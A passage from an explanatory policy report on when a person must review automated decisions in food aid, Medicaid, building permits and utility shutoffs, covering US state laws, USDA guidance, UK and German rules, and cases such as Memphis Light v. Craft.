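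The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) narrows the review duty by defining an AI system as one based on machine learning, which excludes fixed-rule software. The definition also lists content, decisions, predictions and recommendations as separate kinds of output, while the review duty mentions only recommendations and decisions. An agency could therefore argue that a risk score is a prediction and an AI summary is content, and that neither needs review. That argument would be weak for a risk score if staff had instructions to close every case above a certain score, because the score would then work as a recommendation.

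The reviewer must be a state officer or public employee with reasonable training in what AI systems can and cannot do. A contractor's call-centre worker would not qualify. The act covers state and local government, so it could apply to a city's plan-checking software if that software used machine learning. It would not cover Halloran's electric company unless a public body owned the company. The act does not create a penalty, a record-keeping duty or a special remedy for someone whose case went unreviewed. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether agencies are complying.

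### What happened in New York

New York enacted two laws on government use of automated decisions in two years, and neither now requires anyone to review a benefits decision.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, into law in December 2024. The act barred state agencies from using automated systems to help deliver public assistance, or in work that materially affected someone's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". It covered systems that used fixed rules as well as machine learning. Reviewers needed the power to change a decision, but the act described their task as controlling the decision-making process, so it was unclear whether a person had to examine every case. The act also required impact assessments at least every two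 years and prohibited agencies from using automation to displace staff or take over their duties.

Its definition of public assistance excluded federal programmes that the state administers, which seems to leave out SNAP. A New Yorker in Benning's position would have had to rely on the broader wording about effects on a person's welfare.

The review duty was due to take effect a year after the signing, but it never did. On February 14, 2025, Hochul signed an amendment that removed the duty and the impact assessments but kept the job protections, according to the newsletter Byte Back. Agencies instead had to publish lists of the automated tools they used for employment decisions, and the state had to keep an inventory of AI systems that affect the public, including those that influence eligibility for benefits.

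The legislature tried again that summer. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 8295-D* (2025) covered counties, cities, towns and school districts as well as state bodies. It required them to publish lists of their automated tools, assess the tools' effects, and stop using any tool shown by an assessment to be discriminatory. The Senate passed its version by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 143 to 2, and Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025).

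The second act did not clearly restore the duty to review decisions. Its section on impact assessments referred to tools "permitted under section five hundred two" with meaningful human review, but section 502 dealt only with publishing lists. The drafters seem to have copied the phrase from the 2024 act without the prohibition that gave it legal effect. The second act therefore implied that agencies had human reviewers, and it required one of them to sign the assessment.

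Williams reported in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards* that it was unclear at the signing whether lawmakers had agreed to revise the act. On January 8, 2026, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had sponsored both acts, introduced a bill to revise it, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026). The bill became law on February 13, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026). It repealed the second act's requirements for lists and impact assessments of automated decision-making tools, again before those requirements had taken effect.

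The remaining provisions mostly concern government employees. The New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026) is the current version of the article that would have contained the review duty. It covers only the disclosure of tools for employment decisions. Local governments, school districts and public universities must publish similar lists "to the extent feasible", under provisions that expire on July 1, 2028. The job protections and the AI inventory from the law's first amendment also remain. New Yorkers who lose benefits still have their constitutional right to a hearing and any protections in their programme's rules.

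### A person must review if asked

From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people two rights when automated technology materially influences an adverse decision about them. They can get instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data, and they can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" to the extent "commercially reasonable". The law replaces a 2024 act that Colorado never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

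The law covers decisions about public benefits, including eligibility and renewal, which fits Benning's case well. It is less clear whether a benefits office would have to comply. The duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a lender or software contractor better than a state department, and "commercially reasonable" is a strange test for an office that sells nothing. The law also excludes activities involving fraud-prevention technology, so a claimant whose payments stopped because of a fraud flag might have no right to human review under it, even though M-25-21 presumes that fraud detection in federal benefits is high-impact.

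The threshold for the software's role is low, since its output only has to affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in the decision. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, objected to this threshold, noting that California's rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. That presumption would raise the same problem as SCHUFA, because a person can have full authority and still follow the software's output nearly every time. California's rules would not help benefit claimants anyway, because they cover businesses.

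Timing is a bigger problem for someone in Benning's position. Colorado's law allows up to 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the technology's role and the right to a review, and its section on human review doesn't require the decision to be put on hold. A household could lose a month's food aid before learning from this notice that it could ask for a person to review the decision. A review on request is much less useful if the harm happens first, though other rules may require earlier notice, as Goldberg v. Kelly does for welfare.

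Some details are unsettled, and the attorney general must adopt rules by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in late October that businesses would not see final rules until shortly before they had to comply. The chamber asked for at least 12 more months or, failing that, staged deadlines starting with the most important duties, such as human review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary, notes that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, if a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days to correct it before taking action.

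The United Kingdom has made human review on request its general rule. It kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. In the EU, an agency can automate such a decision only if an exception applies.

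The UK act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and it requires organisations to consider how far profiling shaped the result. A token approval should therefore not count as meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about what does. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, because the EU court decided it after Brexit.

The UK kept tighter limits on automated decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as health information. In a case like Halloran's, those limits would apply if a British utility's software read the doctor's certificate before ordering a disconnection. If the software never opened the medical file, the decision would not rely on health data, and the utility might need only the ordinary safeguards, even though that system is more dangerous to her husband.

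### Reasons for requiring a person, and the objections

One reason to require a person is accountability. An adverse decision uses public power against someone, so somebody should have to answer for it. An official can explain the decision at a hearing and, unlike software, can be disciplined for ignoring evidence. This is a good reason to put a named official in charge of the system, with the power to stop it. It is a weaker reason to require a caseworker's signature on every case, because the agency is already responsible for what its software does, and a court can reverse a decision whether or not a caseworker was involved. Requiring a signature may even weaken accountability if the caseworker gets the blame for a system that someone else bought and configured.

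The need for discretion is a stronger reason to require a person to decide. Rule-makers cannot foresee every household's circumstances, and a person can recognise when following the usual rule would defeat its purpose. If the certificate for Halloran's husband had expired yesterday, a sensible employee would keep the power on and call the doctor. But discretion also lets two employees treat identical cases differently, and leaves room for prejudice. A fixed rule can be unfair too, but it applies in the same way to everyone, which makes the unfairness easier to find and correct. How much discretion matters depends on the decision. Applying terms like "good cause" and "hardship" requires judgement, while adding up Benning's wages mostly depends on having accurate figures.

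The main argument for prior review is that it corrects errors. A worker who phoned Benning could learn in a few minutes that she had left her weekend job. Critics reply that people also make many mistakes and are slower than software. The high federal error rates for food aid denials and closures come from offices that already had human workers. A reviewer who tends to trust the software may also miss its errors.

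Whether review is worth the time depends partly on how many errors it catches. Suppose software recommends closing 1,000 food aid cases and is wrong about 100 of them. A worker spends ten minutes on each case, or about 167 hours in total, and catches 60 of the errors. That is less than three hours of work for each eligible household that keeps its food aid, which seems worthwhile. If the worker catches only five errors, it takes about 33 hours per household, and the agency might do more good by fixing the wage database. The worker may also wrongly reverse some correct closures, which would make review less worthwhile.

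Review on request would take far fewer hours, since most people would never ask. But if only 30 of the 100 households whose cases were wrongly closed asked for a review, the other 70 would lose their aid even if the reviewer never made a mistake. The choice between prior review and review on request should depend heavily on how many errors reviewers catch and how many people ask, and an agency could measure both in a pilot.

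Another argument for human review is respect for the person affected, which would apply even if the software were never wrong. Someone about to lose their income should be able to explain their situation to a person who can understand it and respond. In Goldberg, the Supreme Court required a chance to speak in person mainly for the sake of accuracy, but the requirement also gave recipients a part in the decision. But a tired official skimming a file shows the claimant little respect. Some applicants may also prefer a web form to explaining their finances to a stranger, and most would rather be approved quickly than wait for a more respectful process. If respect is the aim, a conversation before an adverse decision would do more than review by an official the claimant never meets.

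Critics also doubt that applicants are the intended beneficiaries. The Empire Center, a New York think tank, called the LOADinG Act a Christmas present for public employee unions. It quoted a union officer who told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." It also noted that the state's office and clerical workforce fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to 14,700 in 2023 as technology improved, and argued that AI could speed up permits, unemployment benefits and licence renewals. Supporters of the second act did argue on applicants' behalf. The New York State AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of unions, objected that agencies were using AI to decide who was eligible for benefits, often without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected.

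The history gives the critics some support. When New York cut back each act, it removed the protections for the public and kept those for staff. That doesn't prove that the unions wanted this result, and it isn't an argument against human review, which was one of the protections removed. A legislature can require review without protecting anyone's job, as Montana's act does. Indiana's trouble after it replaced its career caseworkers suggests that reviewers need to know the work, so job protections may still help applicants indirectly.

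## Which steps in benefits and permit cases are kept for people

General laws on automated decisions tend to apply one duty to a whole case, while rules for a single programme can specify more exactly which steps need a person. The most detailed American example comes from food aid, where Congress reserved certain steps for certain state employees long before states wanted AI to help with them. Permit offices have the added problem that a permit granted by mistake can hurt someone other than the applicant.

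### The merit staff rule in food aid

States must use merit staff, employees hired under a civil service merit system, for SNAP certification. According to USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), certification includes interviewing households, determining their eligibility and benefit levels, and making case changes that may affect either. If software finds a mismatch in Benning's renewal, a merit worker has to decide which income figure is right and set her benefit.

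Congress was choosing between kinds of employee, but the rule also keeps the decision with a person, because software can't hold a civil service job. USDA defends its limits by pointing to states that brought private contractors into certification. In those states, too many people handled each case, many of the new staff knew too little about the programme, and the failures cost the federal government money and harmed applicants. Indiana's experience with its call centre fits that description.

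Other staff can still do many of the tasks that support the decision. They may scan documents, hand out forms and tell a caller why the agency denied her case, though the state must notify USDA if this is a major change in how it runs SNAP. With USDA's prior approval, they may also schedule interviews, help people fill in applications, or join a call with a landlord to confirm the rent. But they may not type anything into a field that could change a household's benefit, or send the notice that someone missed an interview. A contractor could therefore compare Benning's form with the wage database and leave an alert, but a merit worker would have to act on it.

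USDA enforces these limits through federal reimbursement. A state that gives reserved tasks to other staff, or skips a required approval, can lose reimbursement for the cost. Reimbursement covered half of a state's administrative spending until October 1, 2026, when it fell to a quarter, according to NHPR's *SNAP's funding model is starting to change* (2026). An $80,000-a-year caseworker now costs the state $60,000 instead of $40,000. The change makes software and cheaper staff more attractive and leaves USDA with less money to withhold from a state that breaks the rule.

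### Notice, approval or a waiver

USDA issued guidance on automation in January 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The revised memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, distinguishes AI from "bots", which follow fixed rules to do specific tasks in an existing system. The requirements a state must meet before using a tool depend on what the tool does.

| What the state wants to use | What it must do |
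|---|---|
| A bot or virtual agent of a kind USDA has already accepted | Notify USDA of a major change |
| AI, or any other automation that USDA has not listed | Get USDA's approval first |
| Unlisted automation that applies a policy outside the SNAP regulations | Request a waiver |
| Unlisted automation that applies a policy contrary to the Food and Nutrition Act | Request a demonstration project, with a robust evaluation and no added cost |

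Many of the accepted tools are modest. Kentucky's chatbot answers general questions, and New Mexico's "BabyBot" fills in case files with information from hospitals. Georgia's renewal bot gets closer to the decision. When a household has supplied documents electronically for everything it reported, the bot fills in the renewal and flags any mismatches with the information already in the eligibility system. A merit worker then reviews the case and renews it. USDA says the bot prepares the renewal but does not certify it.

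Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico let software automatically process the periodic reports that SNAP households file between renewals if nothing has changed. A merit worker handles any report that is incomplete or mentions a change. USDA doesn't explain why it accepts this, but a likely reason is that the benefit stays at the amount a merit worker last set.

Only one of the listed bots, in Texas, starts an adverse decision. It compares the eligibility system with death records from two government sources, and if it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case to send a notice of adverse action. If the match were wrong, a living person would receive a letter saying their food aid is ending because they are dead. USDA still requires only notification, presumably because a perfect match requires little judgment and the recipient can dispute a mistaken letter.

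States need approval before using tools that rely on machine learning or flag cases for review beyond standard processing. This seems to cover Nevada's risk scores and Washington's proposed pilot. A state must explain how it will reduce bias and how the tool will affect access to the programme, merit staff's duties, security, privacy and fair administration. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals. If Benning appealed, the agency should then be able to show what the tool flagged and which record it relied on.

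It is less clear what would happen to a state that skipped the approval. The merit staff rule comes from a statute and the duty to report major changes comes from a regulation, but the separate approval for AI appears to come from the memo, and USDA guidance generally lacks the force of law.

The duty to report major changes can produce useful evidence, though. USDA's *A Review of Major Changes in Program Design and Management Evaluation Systems* (2026) estimates that 20 states will report about 40 major changes a year, and that 33 of them will meet the department's criteria. A state must then send USDA quarterly reports on how it processes applications, with separate reporting on households with elderly or disabled members. The reports start with the quarter before the pilot or launch and end a year after full implementation. That gives USDA a baseline, so if a bot slowed renewals for disabled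 people, the delay ought to show up in the figures.

### The merit rule under review

On May 14, 2026, USDA told states that it was reviewing the merit staff requirement. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal standards for merit systems, had advised in 2025 that states could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. The Food and Nutrition Act appears to be such a law. USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) nevertheless invited states to propose demonstration projects that use non-merit staff for certification during the review. Under an earlier, undated USDA notice, projects that let non-merit staff conduct interviews had to evaluate the effects on payment accuracy, access and customer service.

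The invitation concerns people and doesn't mention letting software decide, but it could still weaken the human role. A contractor paid by the case would have an obvious reason to accept whatever the software recommended, and its staff might not have the experience to recognize mistakes. However, a state with too few caseworkers may keep people waiting for weeks, and a well-designed project could test whether extra staff help.

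Florida's legislature wanted a company capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations", according to WLRN. With USDA's approval, a contractor's software may identify a suspect case. But correcting the determination changes the household's benefit, and the existing rule reserves that job for merit staff.

### Michigan's case reader

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks a case after staff have gathered the information and before the state pays. In March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state health department, told a legislative committee that the tool helps employees go through cases line by line. Staff could review relatively few cases by hand. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* reports that Knezek expected to scan every case with the tool before payment and concentrate on those most likely to contain an error.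 A separate tool reads payslips and other documents, and staff can check the result.

The department says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision and use the tools to flag discrepancies. It told the Advance that the case reader runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform for building AI applications, and that it does not use public-facing generative AI to process cases. Applicants are told that the state may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Most people would not understand from this wording that AI had read their file.

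Knezek also said that the tool can target the cases "most likely for fraud". That is a different aim from finding payment errors. Most of those are honest mistakes by caseworkers or claimants, according to Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore. The fraud label could affect how staff read a file. A worker who expects fraud may doubt everything Benning says about her weekend job, when someone looking for an arithmetic mistake would probably check the arithmetic.

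Gilman's larger worry is that fraud is hard to detect without accusing honest people, because it is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a tool catches nine of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 59 people, about 50 of them innocent. Gilman says human reviewers are important for this reason, but only if they understand the tool's limits.

In July, the ACLU of Michigan sent the department a letter, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asking whether the state had obtained USDA's approval before launching the tool. It also requested records on the tool's accuracy, including for applicants with limited English or incomplete paperwork, and asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. The reasoning matters in practice because a worker who sees "Income mismatch: state wage database, last quarter"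 knows what to check, which she wouldn't know from "high risk" alone.

The group also fears that the payment error rate gives the state a reason to err towards denial. That incentive is real, but it isn't evidence that MiCARA has caused any wrongful denials. A state can also lower its error rate by catching underpayments. The most useful record on the group's list is probably the count of how many reviewed applications ended in grants, denials or recalculations. Michigan could add the outcomes of similar cases that the tool did not review.

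Federal officials were once clearer about how to classify such a tool. USDA's (2024) framework for state agencies classed software that recommends eligibility decisions as rights-impacting, even when a caseworker reviews the recommendation. USDA also warned that review lowers the risk only if it happens and the reviewer has the right expertise. The framework relied on OMB's 2024 memo, which has since been replaced, so it is a weak basis for demands on Michigan now.

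### Medicaid renews from data

Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, allows more automation than SNAP does. Federal regulations require states to try to renew a person's coverage from reliable data they already have, such as wage records and other benefit files, before asking the person for anything. This is called an ex parte renewal. If the data show the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice, and the person doesn't have to fill in anything unless the notice is wrong.

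If the data are missing or suggest that the person no longer qualifies, the state has to send a renewal form, often already filled in with what it knows, and give the person time to reply. A mismatch in the data alone is not enough to end coverage. If Benning had been on Medicaid, the state would have asked her about the outdated wage record, and her answer would have settled the matter.

This protects people who respond, but someone who has moved or doesn't understand the form can lose coverage without anybody finding that they no longer qualify. In 2023, the federal health department discovered that many states' systems were testing whole households together instead of each person separately. If a mother earned too much, the system might not renew her children automatically, even though children can qualify at higher incomes. The family then received a form, and children whose parents didn't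 return it lost their insurance, although the software had not found them ineligible. About half a million people, many of them children, were due to regain coverage after the department stepped in.

Automated sorting can go wrong for new applicants too. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan whose application the state denied after she lost private insurance. The attorney who got the denial overturned blamed an IT error. The investigation found that Michigan's eligibility system, which also handles SNAP, had wrongly refused people with disabilities or placed them in plans with limited benefits. Deloitte, which runs the system, said it had found no anomaly causing routine denials, and the state said it knew of no widespread problem.

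The new Medicaid work requirement will add another automated check. From January 2027, most adults who qualify through the expansion of Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or a reason for exemption. The 2025 law requires states to verify this from available data, such as payroll records, where possible. If a state can't confirm that someone complies, it must notify them and allow 30 days to respond. People already enrolled keep their coverage during that time.

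Payroll data will work well for someone with a steady job at a large employer, but badly for a house cleaner paid in cash, a volunteer, or a person whose illness doesn't appear in recent medical claims. Those people will have to prove their own cases and are likely to need the most help from staff. The law does not require a caseworker to examine each failed check before the notice goes out. A state could add that step, but it would need enough staff to do it while also renewing expansion adults' coverage every six months instead of once a year.

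States can also use software to decide how much help someone gets. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of Medicaid home care, and thousands of people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on staff could explain how the algorithm worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026). Requiring a person to approve each cut would have achieved little, because that person couldn't have judged whether the number of hours was right.

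### Fixed standards and judgement in permits

Some questions in a building permit case have a fixed standard. The model residential code that most US states use requires an escape window at ground level to have a clear opening of at least five square feet, so an opening of 24 by 30 inches just passes. Software can check that reliably if it has the right measurement. Rudd's software had the right rule but measured the glass instead of the opening.

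Other questions need judgement. The same code lets a building official approve a different design if it is at least as safe as the one the code describes. If Rudd proposed a smaller window plus a second door to the garden, the official would have to decide whether that was safe enough. Requests for a zoning exception for an awkwardly shaped plot and objections that a new building would spoil the character of a street also need judgement.

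US law often calls the first kind of approval ministerial and the second discretionary. In California, permits for many flats like Rudd's are ministerial, so the city must approve plans that meet the published standards. The distinction long predates plan-checking software and is a reasonable first guide to where software can decide.

Germany uses a similar distinction to limit automation. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a law or regulation permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. If the authority has either, a person must be involved. Discretion concerns what the authority does once the facts are clear, as when a statute says that it "may" grant an exemption. A margin of assessment concerns whether a loosely worded condition applies,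 as when examiners judge a candidate's performance.

Under the first condition, an agency can't automate a decision just because it is simple. A law must permit the automation, and Germany has passed one for vehicle registration, for example. An ordinary building permit might meet the second condition, that the decision involves no discretion, because an owner whose plans comply is generally entitled to a permit. Automating it would still require a law, and a request for an exemption would usually involve discretion. Germany's states run building control under their own procedural laws, so the federal section is more a model for building permits than a rule that applies directly.

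A separate provision in German benefits law lets an authority automate a decision if it sees no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must still take account of relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic process would miss. This provision suits Benning better than a test of discretion would, because she needs somebody to hear that the job ended in the spring.

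### Who signs the permit

Los Angeles adopted AI plan checking to speed up rebuilding after the fires of January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom announced that April that the city and county would get free software from Archistar, an Australian company. The software compares drawings with zoning and building rules so that applicants can correct problems before submitting them. The building department still reviews the plans and issues the permit. Under this arrangement, a false warning means an applicant like Rudd has to make a phone call or redraw plans unnecessarily. A false pass is more dangerous if the plan checker assumes the software has already checked the windows.

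Environmental permits leave much less to fixed rules. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US agency has to judge whether a project's effects are significant, which depends partly on the project's location. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre, has developed a set of tools called PermitAI that helps staff search earlier reviews and sort public comments. An agency official remains responsible for the review and signs the decision. The software could still affect the result if it misclassifies an unusual objection and the official never reads it.

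Canada's immigration department uses software to confirm that routine applicants meet the eligibility requirements for some work permits and visitor visas, including work permits for young people under the International Experience Canada programme. An officer still decides whether the person is admissible, which covers matters such as security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The department's policy is that its automated tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. If the software can't confirm eligibility, an officer does a full assessment.

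An officer's name on a refusal may be enough to establish legally that a person made the decision, but it shows little about how the officer reached it. In Haghshenas v. Canada (2023), an applicant challenged the refusal of a work permit partly because the department had used Chinook, a tool that gathers information from applications for officers to review. The Federal Court accepted that software had helped assemble the material but found that an officer had made the decision. It then upheld the decision as reasonable on the record. This approach relies on the record containing what the applicant sent, so it works less well if the tool left something out and the officer never opened the original file.

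### Software may grant, only a person may refuse

The Canadian policy is close to a simple rule that many people find attractive, which is to let software grant applications but require a person to refuse them. Under this rule, simple applications go through quickly and staff handle the cases where someone stands to lose. Medicaid's automatic renewals follow similar logic. Section 35a limits automation according to how much judgement a decision needs, and treats grants and refusals alike.

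The rule works fairly well on Benning's renewal. Her two income figures don't match, so the software can't approve the renewal, and it isn't allowed to close the case. A worker calls her and learns about the weekend job. If the figures had matched, she would have had her renewal in seconds. For SNAP, current law would still require a merit worker to certify it, even though the Illinois bot can process a report of no change.

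But the rule has to define a refusal carefully. Software could renew Benning's food aid at a lower amount based on the $2,650 and count that as a grant, though for her it is a cut. Any result that gives her less than she had, or less than she claimed, should go to a person.

Delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. A SNAP household can't keep receiving benefits beyond the end of its approved period without a new decision. If Benning's flagged case is still waiting for review after that date, her benefits stop even though nobody has refused them. Medicaid generally continues coverage while a state completes a renewal, provided the person has returned what the state asked for. The grant-only rule protects people much better when benefits continue by default until a decision is made.

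States may also be reluctant to grant food aid automatically, because wrongful renewals raise their payment error rate but long delays for eligible households don't.

Rudd's permit is a harder test. The rule helps him, because an official has to look at the drawings before the city refuses and should find the full window opening on the other sheet. But if a neighbour's window really is too small and the software misreads his drawings as compliant, the same rule lets him have his permit at once, which pleases him but endangers his future tenant.

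Later checks reduce that risk. An inspector who visits before anyone moves in can measure a window in a minute. A missing fire barrier behind a finished wall is much harder to find, and fixing it may mean tearing out the wall. A city could let software approve the items an inspector will see and measure, and have a qualified person approve those that construction will hide. This would take somewhat longer, but an overall rule about grants and refusals is too crude for a decision made up of dozens of separate checks.

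Sending only the doubtful cases to staff can also make those cases take longer. Suppose an office has 1,000 applications and ten reviewers who each finish five a day, so it clears them in 20 working days. Software then approves 700 at once. The remaining 300 are harder and each takes a reviewer twice as long, so the ten reviewers finish them in 12 days. If the city cuts the staff to four reviewers, the same 300 take 30 days. The average wait across all applications is still much shorter than before, but people whose cases go to staff generally wait longer. The city should therefore publish waiting times for those cases separately from the overall average.

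Errors against people and errors in their favor also come to light in different ways. Benning will complain if she loses her food aid, and Rudd will complain if he can't build, but people who receive a permit by mistake are unlikely to report it. So an office that lets software grant permits should have a person recheck a random sample of the approvals, including some that the software did not flag.

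## Human contact and review before a utility shutoff

State regulators set most of the steps that a US utility must complete before it disconnects a home. If the home has a smart meter, a billing system can complete nearly all of these steps without anyone looking at the account. No federal rule reserves shutoffs for a particular kind of employee, the way the merit staff rule reserves food aid decisions.

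### From an unpaid bill to a shutoff

When a household misses a payment, some states bar a shutoff until the debt reaches a minimum. *Electric Utility Disconnections* (Carley, Konisky and Nash, 2023) reports a minimum of $300 in Arizona, $50 in Colorado and none in Arkansas. The utility then sends a notice with a shutoff date. The customer can pay, dispute the bill or ask for a payment plan, which spreads the debt over several months on top of new bills.

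The utility also has to check for holds, which postpone a shutoff that would be dangerous. Carley and colleagues counted 45 states with some protection for people with medical conditions, 41 with protection in cold weather and 20 in hot weather. In 41 of the 45 states with medical protections, the customer needs a certificate from a medical provider, so a sick person may be protected only if the certificate gets into the correct customer file.

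If nothing stops the process, the billing system issues a work order to disconnect the meter, which used to require a visit. In Memphis in the early 1970s, according to the US Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a meter reader came to switch off the electricity but left it on if the customer showed him a paid receipt, assured him that payment was in the mail, or explained that illness had prevented payment. The visit served as an informal review because the meter reader could learn things that were not in the file and leave the power on.

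A smart meter with a remote switch lets a utility shut off power without sending a worker to the house. This saves money, spares workers some unpleasant confrontations and gets the power back faster after a customer pays. Southern California Edison told its regulator that about 98% of its reconnections are remote, and its disconnections probably are too. But without a visit, a worker can't notice that someone in the house depends on electric medical equipment, such as an oxygen machine.

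US utilities cut off residential electricity for non-payment 13.5 million times in 2024, and gas 1.6 million times, according to *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information*, an analysis of federal survey data by the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group. One household can account for several of these shutoffs. Carley and colleagues reported nearly 3 million for 2022, but many states did not require utilities to publish their numbers then, so the difference doesn't show a sudden rise.

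Shutoff rates vary widely among utilities. Public Service Company of Oklahoma reported 58 shutoffs for every 100 customers. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power reported a total of 954 shutoffs for the year, after moving in 2023 to stop disconnecting low-income and older customers. The survey results don't show how many shutoffs were mistakes.

### Memphis Light v. Craft

Willie and Mary Craft moved into a Memphis house that had once been a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters. In 1973, the city-owned utility began sending them two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but he did the job badly and the second bill kept coming. The utility cut off their service five times for non-payment.

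Mary Craft missed work several times to visit the utility's offices. One employee told her, apparently without looking into it, that she had to pay the other bill too. In its final notices, the utility told the family to pay or lose service and didn't mention any way to dispute a charge. It handled 33,000 complaints about high bills that year, but one of its officers conceded that it had never sent customers a description of how to resolve one.

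The US Supreme Court ruled for the Crafts by six votes to three. Tennessee law let a utility cut off service only for good cause, and a genuinely disputed bill was not good cause. The Crafts therefore had a legal entitlement to their service, just as the welfare recipients in Goldberg v. Kelly had a legal entitlement to their payments. To decide what procedure the city owed them, the Court weighed the household's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the utility.

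Losing heat or water even briefly can threaten health. The Court also thought mistakes were a real risk "given the necessary reliance on computers", and cited a New York case in which 16% of the complaints that the state regulator investigated led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. Offering a meeting seemed a small burden, because the utility already waited at least 30 days after mailing a bill before cutting off service, which left plenty of time to meet.

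The city therefore had to tell customers how to protest a shutoff and, before it happened, let them take their complaint to an employee with authority to correct the bill. This is much less than the hearing in Goldberg, since an informal conversation could be enough. The Court did not decide whether customers had a right to an impartial decision-maker or a written decision. The employee's authority mattered most, because Mary Craft had already talked to the utility's staff and nobody she reached had fixed the account.

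Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought that a homeowner did not need instructions on how to complain about a bill, and that a customer could always pay and claim a refund. The majority answered that many people can't find the money for an unexpected second bill, and that lawsuits were no substitute because the sums are usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

The ruling covers city utilities because the Fourteenth Amendment applies to governments. Four years earlier, the Court held that a private electric company in Pennsylvania was not acting for the state when it disconnected a customer, even though the state closely regulated it. Investor-owned companies serve about 66% of US customers, so most households depend on their state regulator's rules instead.

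Many of those rules apply only to investor-owned companies, so a city utility's customers may have the constitutional right to dispute a bill but lack the regulator's protections. That right does little for someone whose bill is correct but who can't pay it. At the time of the Memphis case, Tennessee law exempted the city's utility from state regulation. Carley and colleagues found no weather protections in Tennessee and six other states. In 2024, the Memphis utility reported about 47 shutoffs per 100 customers, according to the Energy and Policy Institute.

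### Visits, phone calls and ability to pay

In 2023, 49 states required written notice of a shutoff, but only 21 required a phone call and 20 an attempt to reach the customer in person. Alaska required all three, with at least 15 days' notice, although it has no weather protections against shutoffs.

Contact with a person doesn't always help the customer. The Supreme Court mentioned an earlier case against an Ohio gas company in which the evidence showed hostility and arrogance among debt collection clerks. The remedy was to have a management official investigate every protest. More recently, a man who identified himself as a collections supervisor at PSEG Long Island, a New York utility, told a laughing audience that "people think much better in the dark". A debt collector is a poor choice to decide whether a shutoff is safe.

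A 2024 California law required the state's regulator to decide whether utilities should have to consider a customer's ability to pay before a shutoff. Consumer groups wanted staff to talk with customers about job losses, illness and other circumstances. Utilities objected that they would have to collect a lot of private information, some of which they couldn't verify, and that other customers would have to cover the unpaid debts.

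The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Addressing Requirements of Senate Bill 1142 and Extreme Heat Disconnections Protections* (2025) requires no new individual check of customers' ability to pay. For now, it uses eligibility for two existing discount programmes as a proxy. This is cheap and consistent, but it can't show that someone lost her job last week. However, evidence from consumer groups' telephone hotline suggested that case-by-case treatment was already producing unfair results, with worse treatment for customers who spoke little English. The groups wanted a fixed cap on upfront payments as well as more conversation with customers.

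Most of the new protection in California comes after the shutoff. The first time a large utility disconnects a customer under the new rules, the customer can restore service by joining a payment plan, with no down payment. The utility must reconnect the power within 24 hours if it can do so remotely, or within one business day if it has to send someone, with exceptions for unsafe conditions. This helps families that have run out of money but does little for someone who needs electricity to breathe.

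California also has holds that don't depend on anyone's judgement. Utilities may not disconnect homes when the forecast for the next 72 hours goes above 100°F or below 32°F. The California Public Utilities Commission declined to use a federal heat-risk index, which was still experimental. It instead ordered the large utilities to propose lower regional thresholds for use by May 2026. Software is well suited to this kind of rule because it can compare every address with the forecast every day.

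Britain has gone further in requiring visits. Suppliers there rarely disconnect customers in debt, but they can move them to prepayment meters, which cut the supply when the credit runs out. They can switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely. In February 2023, The Times reported that contractors working for British Gas had broken into vulnerable people's homes to fit prepayment meters. Suppliers then paused forced installations.

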